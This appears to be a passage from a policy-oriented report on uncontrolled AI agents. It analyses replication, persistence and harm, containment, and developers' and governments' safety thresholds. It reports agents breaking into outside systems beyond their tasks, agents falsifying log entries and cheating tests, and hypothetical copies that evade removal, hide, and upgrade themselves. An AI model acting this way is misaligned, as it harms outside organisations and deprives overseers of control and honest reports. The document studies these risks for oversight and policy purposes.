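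Anthropic regards its own cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the set-up was more to blame than the model's aims. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, but says the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. OpenAI, by contrast, calls its agents' behaviour misaligned. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so people's choices about the set-up matter a great deal.

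An agent's purpose is a better guide to whether it will persist than the label given to its behavior. An agent that misbehaves to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep running once the task is done. It would have a reason to keep running if the task had no end, such as keeping a service online, or if the task took much longer than the developer was willing to let the agent run. None of the published cases involved such a task.

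Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in all the cases was that nobody was monitoring the tests. He was less interested in the agents' motives. His criticism is slightly unfair to OpenAI, whose monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack, but the test continued, so the alert did no good.

### What a few self-reported cases can show

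Hugging Face's losses show that agents can harm an outside organisation without leaving any copies of themselves there. One well-documented case is enough to show that this is possible, even if the case was not typical.

James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, points out in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* that the public cannot tell whether such incidents have happened a hundred times during the year, or whether the companies left anything out of their accounts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' intentions, though not necessarily as severe.

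Even honest companies can be wrong about their own record. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) notes that on 28 July, OpenAI reported no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. A week later, OpenAI disclosed another attack, in which its agent had broken into the Medicare portal in June.

The rates in the published reports differ by a factor of almost 2,000. Anthropic found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs it reviewed, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one of every 12. AISI used a hard task, open internet access and mostly recent models, and counted attempts as well as successful break-ins. Neither figure can be applied to agents in ordinary use.

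The records have weaknesses. METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although the falsifications it spotted were small and obvious experiments. Because the transcripts were so long, METR had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that these agents misled it.

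These incidents are only weak evidence that lasting copies are rare. Counting each victim of Anthropic's and Google's models separately, there are 11 cases here, and none produced a copy out of reach. Even if the sample were random, that would be compatible with up to about 24% of all such incidents producing one. But the sample is far from random, because developers found most of these cases in logs of agents that ran on their own or their testers' systems. Those logs would not record a copy's activity after it moved to a stranger's server, so the server's owner might well be the first to notice it.

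## Which threat models need both persistence and harm

OpenAI's agents did all their damage to Hugging Face without leaving a copy of themselves there. But copies that supported themselves through fraud would have to keep running for months or years to do as much damage as a single serious cyberattack. Threat models therefore differ in how long a system has to last, how much harm it has to be able to do, and what evidence would support the threat model.

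### Harm without persistence

A system carrying out a destructive cyberattack needs to keep running only until the attack is over. At Hugging Face, agents got administrator-level access to several clusters in less than 13 hours. If they had then tried to wipe those clusters, they would hardly have needed to run for a full day. Such a system also needs access to something valuable and the skill to destroy it, and the damage is worse if the victim has no usable backups. NotPetya and WannaCry are good evidence that such an attack can cost billions. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that agents can get the necessary access, but no published account of them describes agents setting out to destroy a company's systems.

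Many writers on loss of control have much greater harm in mind. Stix and colleagues estimated that each of 12 scenarios would cost between $30 billion and $550 trillion, so even the least expensive would cost three times as much as NotPetya.

Help with a weapon doesn't require persistence, since a model could give it in one conversation and never run again. The risk depends on whether the help goes beyond what the person could find elsewhere and whether the person has the means to use it, and replication tests don't measure either.

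Extinction is a partial exception because, by one account, it would require persistence, even though a single act could be enough for a catastrophe. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, a policy research organisation, says a team of three examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They thought disease could plausibly do it, but even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. After society had begun to collapse, the AI would have to keep acting against the survivors without human maintenance.

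### Persistence without harm

A population of copies can impose costs even if the copies never do anything. If cleaning one infected machine costs $50 (an invented figure), cleaning a million costs $50 million. This cost depends on how many machines the copies have reached, and hardly at all on how long they have been there.

*Personality Self-Replicators* likens replicating agents to computer viruses, which do not threaten civilisation but still waste people's money and time and reduce their trust. Some of that money and time goes on defending against attacks that may never come. The loss of trust is harder to measure. People might become more suspicious of ordinary emails, freelancers or online accounts if they knew that uncontrolled agents were circulating, but no one has measured this effect.

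### Threat models that need both

Continuing fraud needs persistence as well as harm, although the harm on any one day can be small. Suppose strong copies on rented chips each steal only the $885 a day they need for rent. A thousand of them would take more than four years to do $1.4 billion of damage, the point at which Stix and colleagues start using the term bounded loss of control. Ten thousand would take about five months. A thousand small copies stealing $11.52 a day each would need more than 300 years. To do damage on a national scale, there would have to be a great many copies, or they would have to last for years or steal much more than they needed, as human criminals usually do.

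Extortion takes less time per victim, because a copy only has to last until the victim pays or refuses. A single case is close to one-off harm, but persistence matters when the copies go on to new victims.

A population that gathers resources would probably need years, unless it stole on a large scale. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually the same as acquiring resources, because people can easily swap it for goods and services. The hard part is earning more than the rent. If a thousand strong copies each earned $1,000 a day, together they would save about $42 million a year after rent, enough to rent another 130 copies for a year and grow by 13%. No agent has yet shown that it can earn even its rent. At first the harm would be theft, or close to nothing if the copies earned their income honestly. Anyone who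 expects worse harm has to explain what the population would buy with the money.

The most demanding threat model is a hidden base, a population that stays out of sight for years and then supports a bid for power. Vermeer's team, according to Scientific American, identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
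- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people.

Only the last two have much to do with persistence, so a population could hide for ten years and still be far from dangerous. Seizing power might require less than causing extinction, but still far more than surviving. There is no known case of a hidden AI base. The nearest evidence is spying malware that stayed in company networks for nearly 400 days, but that software was small and people directed it.

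It is also unclear what a system would gain by waiting. One that could already seize power would not need to maintain a base for years, and a weak one would gain little from hiding unless it became stronger in the meantime.

### Worms that people launch and agents that copy their instructions

Air and colleagues distinguish AI worms that people deliberately release from agents that replicate on their own initiative. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, profiles only systems that nobody directs. The person who launches a worm supplies the motive, so a threat model for worms need not explain why an AI would try to spread or do damage. Air and colleagues think that even people with few resources may soon be able to launch a worm. How long it must last depends on its purpose, which could be to wipe machines within hours or to steal from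 their owners for years. Arresting the person who launched it might not stop it, because copies that carry their own model do not need orders.

Agents that copy only their instructions would mostly do ongoing harm, such as the scams and spam that *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts. Defenders would first have to notice such an agent, which by default looks like any small web service that calls a language model. In a 2026 reply to readers, the essay's author put the chance of serious harm from these agents that year below 20%, not counting scams that people start. One reason was that open-weight models were still poor at long tasks. The agents would therefore depend on the few companies that host good enough models, and those companies could shut them out.

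| Threat model | Persistence needed | Harm needed | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single destructive cyberattack | Hours to days | Severe damage in one act | NotPetya, WannaCry, the 2026 incidents |
| Help with a weapon | None | Expert help to someone able to use it | Tests of how much models help people |
| Nuisance population | Months to years | Only clean-up costs and lost trust | Conficker, Mozi |
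| Continuing fraud or extortion | Months to years | Small daily losses or repeated ransoms | Emotet, chip rental prices |
| Population that gathers resources | Probably years | Theft at first, then whatever the resources make possible | Freelance scores, chip rental prices |
| Hidden base for a later bid for power | Years | The ability to seize power | No known case; long-lived spying malware is the nearest |
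| AI worm launched by people | Hours to years, depending on its purpose | Whatever its maker intends | Laboratory worms, ordinary malware |
| Instruction-copying replicator | Weeks or longer | Scams, spam and stolen computing power | Three weeks' use of METR's stolen key; no known outbreak |

### A weak replicator that survives for years

One hypothetical case is hard to place in the table. A thousand copies of a small open-weight model run on other people's idle home computers and do nothing except keep themselves running. At $1.60 a day each for electricity, they would cost the computers' owners about $584,000 a year, which is a minor nuisance. But the copies might still be running three years later, when anyone can download a much better model.

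Surviving that long is already difficult. At least 100 of the thousand copies would be left after three years only if the removal rate exceeded the copying rate by no more than about 0.21 percentage points a day. Conficker's typical rate of decline was slow enough that about 250 copies would remain.

The copies could probably upgrade themselves in the narrow sense of installing a newer model, which takes much the same skills as installing another copy of the old one. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a model other than itself in most of Palisade's runs. The new model would have to fit on the same hardware, but small models are improving. In the same tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-122B, an earlier model more than four times its size. The difference could be partly luck, since each model had fewer than 50 runs.

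However, the upgraded system would be a different one, because the old weights would be gone and only the instructions, the notes and the access to machines would carry over. The new model might refuse to continue, or interpret the old instructions differently. The copies would also need a reason to switch, since a system that works well enough to survive has no obvious need to replace itself.

A better model would not guarantee growth either, because the copies would still have to multiply faster than they disappeared. Suppose that an attempt takes a month, each success adds one copy, and 10% of copies disappear every month. At a success rate of 10%, the population stays the same size. If a better model raised the success rate to 20%, the population would grow almost tenfold in two years. But defenders would have better models too. If they raised the monthly losses to 25%, the population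 would shrink to less than a third of its size in the same period, even with the 20% success rate.

Upgrading could have a more sudden effect on copies that work together. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, a population of cooperating copies grows only above a critical size of about 463. They warn that each new generation of models may lower this threshold. If a better model lowered it to 200 (an invented number), a group of 300 that had been shrinking would start to grow as soon as it adopted the model. This is the best theoretical reason to care about a weak population that persists, though nobody has measured a critical size for real agents.

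Newer systems might still make the old one irrelevant, because anyone could run them on better hardware without having to hide. In the online debate about rogue agents after the Hugging Face attack, one participant answered that a replicator does not have to match the leading models at everything, only at spreading and avoiding removal. The reply was that defenders with the best models keep raising the level of skill needed for both. This seems right for well-defended networks, but much less so for a video recorder that its owner has forgotten about.

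What an old population has, and a newly launched system lacks, is access. Emotet's operators sold theirs to other criminals, and the address that Sekoia took over for $7 could have commanded the whole PlugX botnet. For the weak replicator to become dangerous, five things would have to be true:

1. Enough copies survive until a much better model appears that can run on their hardware.
2. They switch to it, and the new model goes on replicating.
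3. Defenders do not use equally good models to remove them first.
4. The upgraded copies do serious damage, whether on their own initiative, on someone's orders or as a side effect of spreading.
5. Their existing access lets them do more damage than a newly launched system could.

If the fifth condition fails, the danger comes from the new model, and removing the old population would hardly reduce it. A population on a thousand home computers would probably fail this condition, because those computers give access to little of value. A population inside a thousand company networks would be much more concerning, even if its current model were just as weak.

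### Containing a system and removing it

When a single act does the harm, defenders have to prevent it or stop it within minutes or hours. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its agents, which would be too slow for an attack that might be over in two. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends "circuit breakers" for accidental losses of control, which are automatic measures set up in advance, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. A false alarm can do fairly little harm, because people can quickly reverse these measures.

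Gruetzemacher recommends a different approach for AI systems that deliberately resist control. Officials would authorise increasingly severe measures one step at a time, and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. But a deliberate attack can also be very fast, and may be over before anyone has authorised the second step. Gruetzemacher allows automatic measures against hostile systems only in extreme circumstances.

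Where harm accumulates, defenders need to be able to find and remove copies. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops a system from doing further harm, from neutralisation, which eliminates it. If people lift containment before neutralising the system, they face roughly the same threat as before. The police operation against Emotet, for example, contained the botnet but did not neutralise it, and its operators rebuilt it within a year.

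The balance between removing copies and reducing harm varies between threat models. Fraud calls for removal, but banks and payment firms can also reduce the harm while copies are still running. For instruction-copying agents, *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies, model providers and payment firms each plan in advance how to detect and block them. If people launched a worm, the police can look for them, but somebody still has to clean the machines. If an AI has already given someone help with a weapon, removing the AI doesn't undo that help, so developers have to rely on refusals and other safeguards beforehand.

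Gruetzemacher also rates hostile systems on two scales, their strategic capability and how deeply they have embedded themselves in critical infrastructure. A weak system with little foothold is a "nuisance rogue", while weak copies spread over many devices form an "ARA swarm". A highly capable system that has just escaped is in the "self-exfiltration window", when it still depends on a few computers that people can identify. Quick containment matters most during this window, because the potential harm is already high and the persistence is still low. If defenders miss it, they face a capable and entrenched system, which Gruetzemacher calls a "rogue AI".

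This comes close to assessing harm and persistence separately, but the second scale combines how hard the copies are to remove with how much society depends on the systems they run on. Mozi is hard to remove completely, but if defenders could find every device it infects, they could switch them all off with little disruption. A single copy in a hospital's control system might be easy to find but disruptive to shut down.

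Companies have started to build ways to stop dangerous AI systems in an emergency. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### RAND's studies of loss-of-control emergencies

Governments would also have to decide when an incident has become an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that the industry's safety frameworks had no clear threshold for this. They warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected the risk. They recommended that developers write procedures for escalating an alarm and practise them regularly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.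 The missing threshold matters most for slow-growing populations, because a deadly attack can be recognised as an emergency without one.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which people had to make such decisions. RAND ran the same two-hour scenario four times with a total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials. Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

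The participants cared most about who was responsible, because the answers called for incompatible responses. They considered the attack an act of war if China had launched it, but wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They also looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening critical infrastructure defences. They wanted to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, but did not know whether the government could do this or what the side effects on society would be. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as in the scenario.

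The exercise shows what a few dozen informed people would worry about, but not how likely such an attack is. Because the deaths came first, it also doesn't show whether officials would react strongly to agents that were spreading but had hurt nobody. It does suggest that even a nuisance population could mislead investigators of a future attack, who would find uncontrolled agents on many networks whether or not those agents were responsible, and might blame the wrong party.

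Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an extreme case, high on both persistence and harm, in which an AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. Vermeer examined three measures, limited to those with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice, and found serious problems with each.

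The first is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions. Buildings could shield the data centres, the main target, while the pulse might cripple the power grids that people depend on. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

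The second is to shut down the internet. This would disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and many industrial systems. Vermeer doubts that a complete shutdown is feasible. Vermeer also points out that it would only hinder the AI, so people would still have to remove it, and they couldn't use the internet to coordinate their work.

The copying-and-removal model gives a rough idea of how long bystanders might have to wait. In the earlier example, 100 copies became about 148,000 within a year, with a copying rate of 10% a day and a removal rate of 8%. If a shutdown then stopped all copying and removal continued at the same rate, the population would take about five months to fall to a single copy. If the authorities ended the shutdown after 30 days, about 13,400 copies would be left, and the population would return to its previous size four months later. A shutdown that began when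 there were only 100 copies would still have to last about two months.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would find and delete it, and others, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power it needs. This would probably do less damage to bystanders, but it is speculative, and people might lose control of the new programs. Vermeer treats an off switch for the vermin as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it, but a government that left it out would be starting another uncontrolled replication.

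Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. If people know which computers the AI is using, local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre would probably be better than any of the three. Gruetzemacher estimates that shutting down critical infrastructure would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control altogether. Backup power and reserves of food and medicine would reduce this harm and make officials more willing to act when they had to.

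### Whether persistence alone is an emergency

The best argument for treating any surviving population as an emergency is that removal is cheapest at the start. Suppose defenders discover ten copies, the population doubles every ten days, and removing each copy costs $10,000. Removing them all immediately would cost $100,000. After three months there would be 5,120 copies, and removing them would cost about $51 million. *Personality Self-Replicators* similarly warns that people might be able to wipe out replicating agents early on, but not after evolutionary selection has begun to improve them.

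Waiting for harm could also mean acting too late. A population that has caused no harm for three years could still adopt a more dangerous model, pass its critical size or come under a criminal's control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that reliable autonomous replication could by itself mean a permanent loss of human control, because shutting down servers or monitoring requests to a hosted model would no longer work. Air and colleagues warn that there would be "no single off switch". Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which people may not know when they lost control until long afterwards.

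The reply is that being unable to remove something does not make it dangerous. Nobody ever removed Conficker completely, and daily life continued. Many populations would shrink without any special effort, and others would stay too weak to matter, but emergency measures are certain to hurt bystanders. Stix and colleagues worry that a vague definition of loss of control could lead to "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of real threats. If officials declared an emergency over every persistent population, it might be harder to get support for drastic action when one was about to do serious damage.

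Both sides have a point, because "emergency" can mean two things. It can mean that someone should investigate today and remove the copies while there are few of them. Persistence alone justifies that, particularly if the number of copies is growing or nobody knows which model they run. "Emergency" can also mean that the authorities are justified in shutting down networks and power supplies that other people need. That requires evidence that the system could do very great harm and that milder measures would fail.

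The size of the possible harm matters even for an ordinary clean-up. If the ten copies had a one in 1,000 chance of eventually causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $1 million. It would be worth spending $100,000 to remove them at once, but not $51 million three months later. People who fear a takeover would say $1 billion is far too low. At $1 trillion, the expected damage would be $1 billion and even the late clean-up would be worth the money, though a two-month shutdown of the internet would almost certainly cost more than it saved.

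## What evaluators, developers and governments assess

AI companies decide how to respond to dangerous abilities largely under safety policies they wrote themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one. Most of these policies rely on thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must act, for example by adding safeguards. When METR first compared the policies in August 2024, its examples of dangerous abilities included autonomous replication and help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since dropped their replication thresholds or given them less weight.

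### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in either of the first two needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified them.

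In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication from a broader category called Model Autonomy to a list of "Research Categories", for which it promises only to develop threat models and tests. To meet its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, a model must be able to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown", obtain what it needs to keep running and grow, and also commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm.

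OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a thousand copies of a strong model each stole $885 a day to rent computing power, they would take about 310 years to do even $100 billion of damage. They could therefore persist for decades without causing severe harm by that definition.

The definition also excludes harm that relies on abilities from the tracked categories. Read strictly, it leaves out a replicator that spreads by hacking, which would come under cybersecurity instead. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it means the definition would not cover the worms in the Palisade and Toronto experiments, which both spread by breaking into machines.

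If a model meets the definition, OpenAI's listed response is to make replication a tracked category. A positive result would therefore not delay a release by itself, although a tracked category could do so later.

OpenAI said it made the move because the threat models for replication were "not yet sufficiently mature". A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last criterion suits one-off harm. Ongoing harm would meet it only if people had no feasible way to remove the copies or repair the damage, so persistence could matter a great deal to whether replication qualifies. OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria replication failed.

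Events in 2026 showed how much more a tracked category can trigger. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run, partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever is monitored.

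OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating but judged the safeguards good enough for release. One test gave agents a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is evidence about a model's willingness to do unauthorised harm, and has little to do with whether it could copy itself or survive.

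Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. The company's announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention replication.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", measured by its success on a set of test tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint for general autonomy, based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing, but not automatically to stronger safeguards.

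Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. The new version requires the company to explain in regular Risk Reports how much risk its models pose and why. Two weeks earlier, when assessing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) had found that "confidently ruling out" its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. Claude Opus 4.6 also had the best results in Palisade's copying test.

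Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its case on misalignment on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None is specifically about replication. A model's high score on a copying test would presumably count as evidence against one or more of these claims, without triggering a fixed response.

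The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, but that distinction is between kinds of damage. A population of copies could be very hard to remove without having done any irreversible damage.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, had mixed views on the February rewrite. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports but notes they still rely mostly on the company's own account. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, though it thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep.

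Google DeepMind had the clearest threshold for persistence. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed to identify the levels of ability at which models might pose severe risks. One level described a model that could acquire resources and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". This level covered both replication and persistence, and did not require the model to cause harm. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, dropped the level and added an approach to deceptive AI systems.

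The misalignment section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (current version 3.1, April 2026) has levels for automated AI research and for "stealth and situational awareness", roughly a model's ability to avoid oversight and understand its own circumstances. Stealth would help a system last longer, but a model could be very good at hiding and still be unable to install a copy of itself. The stealth level is only a "tracked" one, a new type that Google DeepMind added alongside its critical levels. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement and has little external accountability.

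### METR's verdicts on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR assessed replication more directly in 2025. In August it concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through "rogue replication", and in November it came to a similar conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for programming.

METR's main measurement for both verdicts was the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. Neither verdict depended on observing a model try to survive. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range for the latter from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

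The conclusion depended on inferring a lack of ability from this measurement. A system operating on its own would have to earn money, install copies and deal with unexpected obstacles for weeks. With a 50% chance of completing each task, it would very rarely complete a long series of them, although it could often try again and some of the upkeep would be easier. A horizon of two or three hours was therefore reassuring.

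METR also had to check whether GPT-5 was hiding its abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped show that it was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found many instances of cheating. METR relied partly on information from OpenAI, the model's developer, whose answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

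For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR mostly extended the earlier argument. It had already judged that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. It found that the new model fit the existing trend, and that OpenAI had made no critical changes to the model's design, training incentives or access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report.

This argument is sound because a threat model that needs both persistence and harm can be rejected if either is missing, so METR did not have to measure how much damage the models could do. But the argument gives no reason to think that a model that can keep itself running would be harmless.

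In Palisade's later tests, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never made a working copy, which supports METR's verdicts on the two 2025 models. But GPT-5.4 sometimes did, and by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face. Nobody could now use METR's reasoning for a leading model without new evidence. METR had warned that its approach would need considerable work as models improved.

METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) analyses a somewhat different danger, "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. These agents might run on the developer's own computers, where they would not need to steal weights or rent hardware.

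### The EU's code and California's SB 53

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists self-replication as one of several possible sources of loss of control, along with deception and power-seeking. Developers who sign it have to assess this risk and, because the code sets no threshold for replication, decide for themselves whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they have to reduce it or withhold the model.

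Its rules on reporting are more specific. A signatory must notify the EU's AI Office within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying out its own weights. The company would have to report this even if the copy had not yet harmed anyone. An open-weight model would not trigger the rule merely by copying itself, since its weights are already public.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, focuses mainly on harm. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. A model "evading the control" of its developer or user counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to harm on that scale.

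The law's phrase "single incident" is hard to apply to ongoing harm. A thousand strong copies that stole money to pay their rent would take about three years to do $1 billion of damage, through many small thefts. A court might treat these thefts as one incident because they share a cause, but the law is unclear on this.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a population of copies that had only taken money or computing power would not qualify on that ground. It might still qualify because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

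OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both sets of rules. The framework's definition of loss of control includes evading a developer's controls and autonomous acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. The EU's code lists self-replication as a source of this risk, but OpenAI's list omits it and includes self-improvement twice.

Persistence appears only in the highest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control. One example in that tier is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This describes persistence better than most descriptions do, because it includes people trying to stop the system. But the tier also requires a model to outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, so a less capable system that was hard to remove would not reach it. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory,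 except for risks from self-improvement. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards.

### Red lines

In March 2024, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and signed a statement on "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Another was that no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Unlike the cyberattack line, the replication line applies even if the system does no damage.

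On a literal reading, several models have already crossed the line, because it concerns what a system is able to do. The Fudan team asked its systems to copy themselves and provided the second device, which arguably counts as approval and assistance, but a program that can copy itself on request can probably also do so without approval.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Its suggested bans include one on systems that can replicate without human authorisation and one on systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. The second comes closer to a standard for persistence. Neither ban is binding, so violating one has no automatic consequence.

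| Document | Copying | Lasting | Harm | Result of a positive finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Required | Required | Must be severe | Replication becomes a tracked category |
| Anthropic's current policy and Risk Report | No separate claim | No separate claim | Main concern | Evidence in a wider risk argument |
| Google DeepMind's first framework | Required | Required | Not required | Stronger safeguards |
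| Google DeepMind's current misalignment levels | No level | Indirectly, through stealth | Indirectly | Depends on the level |
| METR's 2025 verdicts | Indirectly, through long tasks | Indirectly, through long tasks | Not measured | A published judgement |
| EU code | Named as a source of risk | Loss of ability to shut down | Assessed | Mitigation or no release; report if weights leave |
| SB 53 | Not named | Not named | Required | Disclosure and incident reports |
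| Beijing statement | Enough by itself | Not required | Not required | None |

### Whether companies moved the threshold

The companies have a reasonable argument for demoting replication. Copying does no harm by itself, and a company that treated every successful copy as a crisis would have less attention for abilities that could kill people. OpenAI also pointed out that it tests self-improvement and replication differently, so combining them in one category made little sense. Fortune (2025) reports that experts were split over OpenAI's changes. Some praised a stronger emphasis on replication, although OpenAI had just moved it to a lesser category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise critical review, also approves of the research categories.

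Other critics thought OpenAI should have kept tracking replication at the top level. They objected to a rule that an ability matters only once somebody can describe the specific disaster it would cause, because a system that can survive on its own may do damage nobody has foreseen. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes Anthropic's October 2024 changes for including almost nothing on replication, apart from a note that it might deserve attention. The earlier policy had aimed to contain models that might copy themselves out, while the new one dealt only with the security of the weights.

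Anthropic had also changed the tasks in its autonomy test before it updated its policy. It later acknowledged that one could read the old policy as requiring the update first, but it called the original tasks placeholders and considered the new ones a stronger test.

Critics suspect that the companies moved the threshold because their models were about to reach it, and the dates are compatible with this. All three companies made their changes between October 2024 and April 2025, and scores on the AI Security Institute's replication tests rose steeply between 2023 and 2025. But no public result shows that a model had crossed one of the old thresholds when its developer removed it. Even Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, rarely succeeded in Palisade's test. The companies seem to have acted before their models had the ability, which makes it less likely that they were hiding a result that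 crossed a threshold. The changes also meant that when copying became much more reliable in 2026, it no longer triggered any definite response.

Some of the old thresholds would not have triggered a response by now. Google DeepMind's original version required a model to acquire resources and keep copies running on rented hardware, and no agent has shown that it can earn enough to pay for that hardware. Critics who say the ability has arrived are right about copying in easy conditions, but it is too early to say that models can support themselves.

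A threshold is also useless if the company misjudges what its model can do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company began to let METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations work inside it. They will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, so they may be able to catch such a mistake earlier.
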